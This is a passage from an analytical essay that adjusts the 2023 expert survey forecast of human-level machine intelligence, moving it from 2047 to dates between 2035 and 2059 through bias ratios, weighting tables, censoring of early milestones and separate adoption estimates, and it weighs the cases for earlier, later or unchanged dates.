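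The headline forecast is a wait of 24 years, from 2023 to 2047. If surveys resemble projects with a ratio of 1.5, roughly that of railways, *b* is ln(1.5), or 0.41, and the corrected wait is 36 years, which moves the date to 2059. With a ratio of 0.5, which can represent the AI milestones that came early, *b* is −0.69, the wait is 12 years and the date is 2035.

A reader who finds the two ratios equally plausible can average their logarithms. The average is −0.14, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.87, a wait of 20.8 years and an arrival date of about 2044.

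The ratios are inputs to be argued for, and the formula can't supply the argument. Even the small shift from 2047 to 2044 comes from the choice of numbers. A ratio of 0.5 is a twofold error, while 1.5 is a smaller error in the other direction, so equal weights lead to an earlier date. Had the early ratio been 0.67, the two would have cancelled exactly. The weights matter just as much:

| Weight on the project ratio of 1.5 | Combined ratio | Date |
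|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 2059 |
| 75% | 1.14 | 2050 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 2044 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 2039 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 2035 |

The date stays at 2047 if the project ratio gets 63 percent of the weight.

Uncertainty about the direction of the bias widens the range of likely dates more than it moves the median. Assuming the usual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a reader who was certain that the ratio was 1 would give HLMI about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2038 and 2063. If ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 were equally likely, the same two-thirds chance would cover 2032 to 2069. The range grows from 25 years to 37, while the median moves by three years.

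### Where corrections go wrong

The ratio of 0.5 is especially easy to get by mistake, since it may come only from milestones that AI has already reached. About three years have passed since the October 2023 survey, so if AI has reached a milestone that respondents placed ten years away, the duration ratio can't be more than about 0.3, whatever their bias. The ratio of 0.06 for a Millennium problem has the same weakness, because a forecast of about 2054 could have a ratio by now only if it was far too late. To avoid this censoring, an estimate of *b* has to include the milestones that are still pending.

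Respondents may also have corrected themselves already. In 2022 they forecast HLMI in 37 years, or about 2060. Someone who knew then that this was twice too long would have halved it and arrived at about 2041. A year later the respondents had moved their forecast to 2047, which closed 13 of the 19 years between 2060 and 2041. Getting from the new forecast to 2041 takes a ratio of 0.75, and a reader who applies 0.5 again gets 2035. Todd's forecasts show how quickly a ratio based on past errors can become outdated. By the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that made his early forecasts too slow, and his later ones were more accurate. One later forecast may turn out too high. It puts the leading AI companies' annual revenue at $225 billion by the end of 2026.

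There is weak evidence that ESPAI respondents also allow for some delay. They estimated how far their own areas of AI had come toward human level since they started working in them. At the same average pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, five years sooner than the direct forecast for HLMI. The comparison is loose, because matching humans in one area of AI requires less than matching them at every task, and the calculation ignores the acceleration that 60 percent of respondents reported. But lengthening the 24-year HLMI forecast by half might add a delay that some respondents had already included.

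Many people correct the median and leave the rest of the curve alone. If the waits are too short by a third, they are too short everywhere, so the ratio should multiply all of them:

| Correction | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Ratio of 1.5 | 2035 | 2059 | 2154 |
| Ratio of 0.5 | 2027 | 2035 | 2067 |

Adding 12 years to every date, instead of multiplying every wait by the same ratio, would shift the early dates too much. The 20 percent date would move from 2031 to 2043, which more than doubles an 8-year wait, while a 24-year wait would grow by only half. The ratio-adjusted curves are still too narrow, because each treats its ratio as certain.

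The ratio of 1.5 comes from people who planned their own work, and few ESPAI respondents resemble them. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Respondents' answers also vary with factors that have no obvious connection to planning. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A single multiplier would not remove that difference.

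Readers can also mistake a forecast of what machines could do for a forecast of what businesses will do with them. For the occupation question, as for HLMI, respondents had to think of feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain the late date, but it was not part of the question.

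A forecast of when jobs will be affected needs a separate estimate for adoption, adjusted by its own ratio. Suppose someone expects HLMI 24 years after 2023 and then 16 years of adoption. Halving the whole 40 years gives 2043. But if the early AI milestones are a guide only to capability, and adoption runs late as construction does, the 24 years become 12 and the 16 become 24, which gives 2059.

Finally, the survey is from 2023, and the fact that HLMI has not arrived in the three years since is also evidence. Respondents gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, and almost all of that time has passed. Removing those 10 points leaves 90, and half of 90 is 45, so the new median is the year in which the old curve reaches 55 percent. Based on the curve's 50 and 80 percent dates, that is roughly 2052. The passage of time alone has therefore moved the median about five years later.

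The other news since 2023 mostly points the opposite way. In that survey, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematics problem. AI solved such problems within three years. People surveyed today would know this, so the old answers need updating before anyone estimates the remaining bias.

### The case for a later date

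One argument for moving the date later is that HLMI, by definition, requires machines to be better and cheaper at *every* task, including installing the wiring in a house, so it can't arrive until they have the last ability they need. In this respect it is more like a building that needs all its parts than an invention that needs one success. Researchers asked about particular jobs also gave much later dates than those asked about tasks in general, as one would expect if the second group overlooked obstacles. *The Year 2000* shows that technology forecasters can predict dates that are much too early even when they are not planning their own projects.

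*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* uses Adamczewski's results to argue that the usual reports of the survey make experts' timelines look shorter than they are. Its author offers to bet against people who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does.

That is a good argument for reporting the occupation answers but a weaker one for moving the date, because it shows what the experts believe and not whether they are right. If thinking about hard jobs made respondents more realistic, the pooled date of 2073 already reflects that, and multiplying its 50 years by 1.5, which gives 2098, would count the same obstacles twice. No one has shown that the more pessimistic group forecasts better, and on mathematics the respondents' long forecasts were far too long. The argument from the definition is stronger, but it depends on physical work remaining difficult after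 AI has mastered the rest.

### The case for an earlier date

Recent experience favors an earlier date. Since 2022, most observers have underestimated what AI would be able to do, and the ESPAI respondents' error about mathematics was the largest known. Forecasters have also underestimated how much customers would spend on AI. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Other methods also give earlier dates than the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

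AI may also speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave about an even chance to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years. If both the forecast and the argument are right, an estimate of 2047 is much too late.

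But the early milestones are the abilities that AI acquired first, and HLMI can't arrive until AI has acquired the last one it needs. Suppose HLMI needs ten abilities, each with a median wait of 12 years, half of the survey's 24. If the waits are independent and vary as in the worked example, the median wait for the last of the ten is 25 years, which gives 2048. HLMI would then arrive about when the survey forecast, even though every ability came in half the expected time. General-purpose models probably make the abilities less independent, since one better model can improve many of them, and that would shorten the wait for the last one.

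The forecast for 2027 is also about research rather than every task, and much of it rests on one rough estimate about one company. Some bold dates are too vague to count as evidence. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The LEAP experts knew about most of the recent progress and still gave 2050 for something easier than HLMI.

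### The case for leaving the date alone

A Rethink Priorities researcher scored the 2016 milestone forecasts and found that the original dates did better than dates moved earlier or later by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. These results don't clearly show which way respondents err, so a correction may add only the reader's own opinion.

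This is the best default for the middle of the curve, but one-year forecasts of test scores can't show whose date for HLMI is right, because people who agree about next year's scores can disagree about what will follow from them. Epoch AI notes that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects on society. Leaving the date alone also means choosing among 2040, 2047, 2057 and 2073, which all come from the same survey.

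A reader who sets *b* to zero should still admit that this value could be wrong. If *b* is centered on zero but as uncertain as in the worked example, where the ratio could be 1.5 or 0.5, the median stays at 2047. The range with a two-thirds chance of containing the date widens from 2038–2063 to about 2034–2073.
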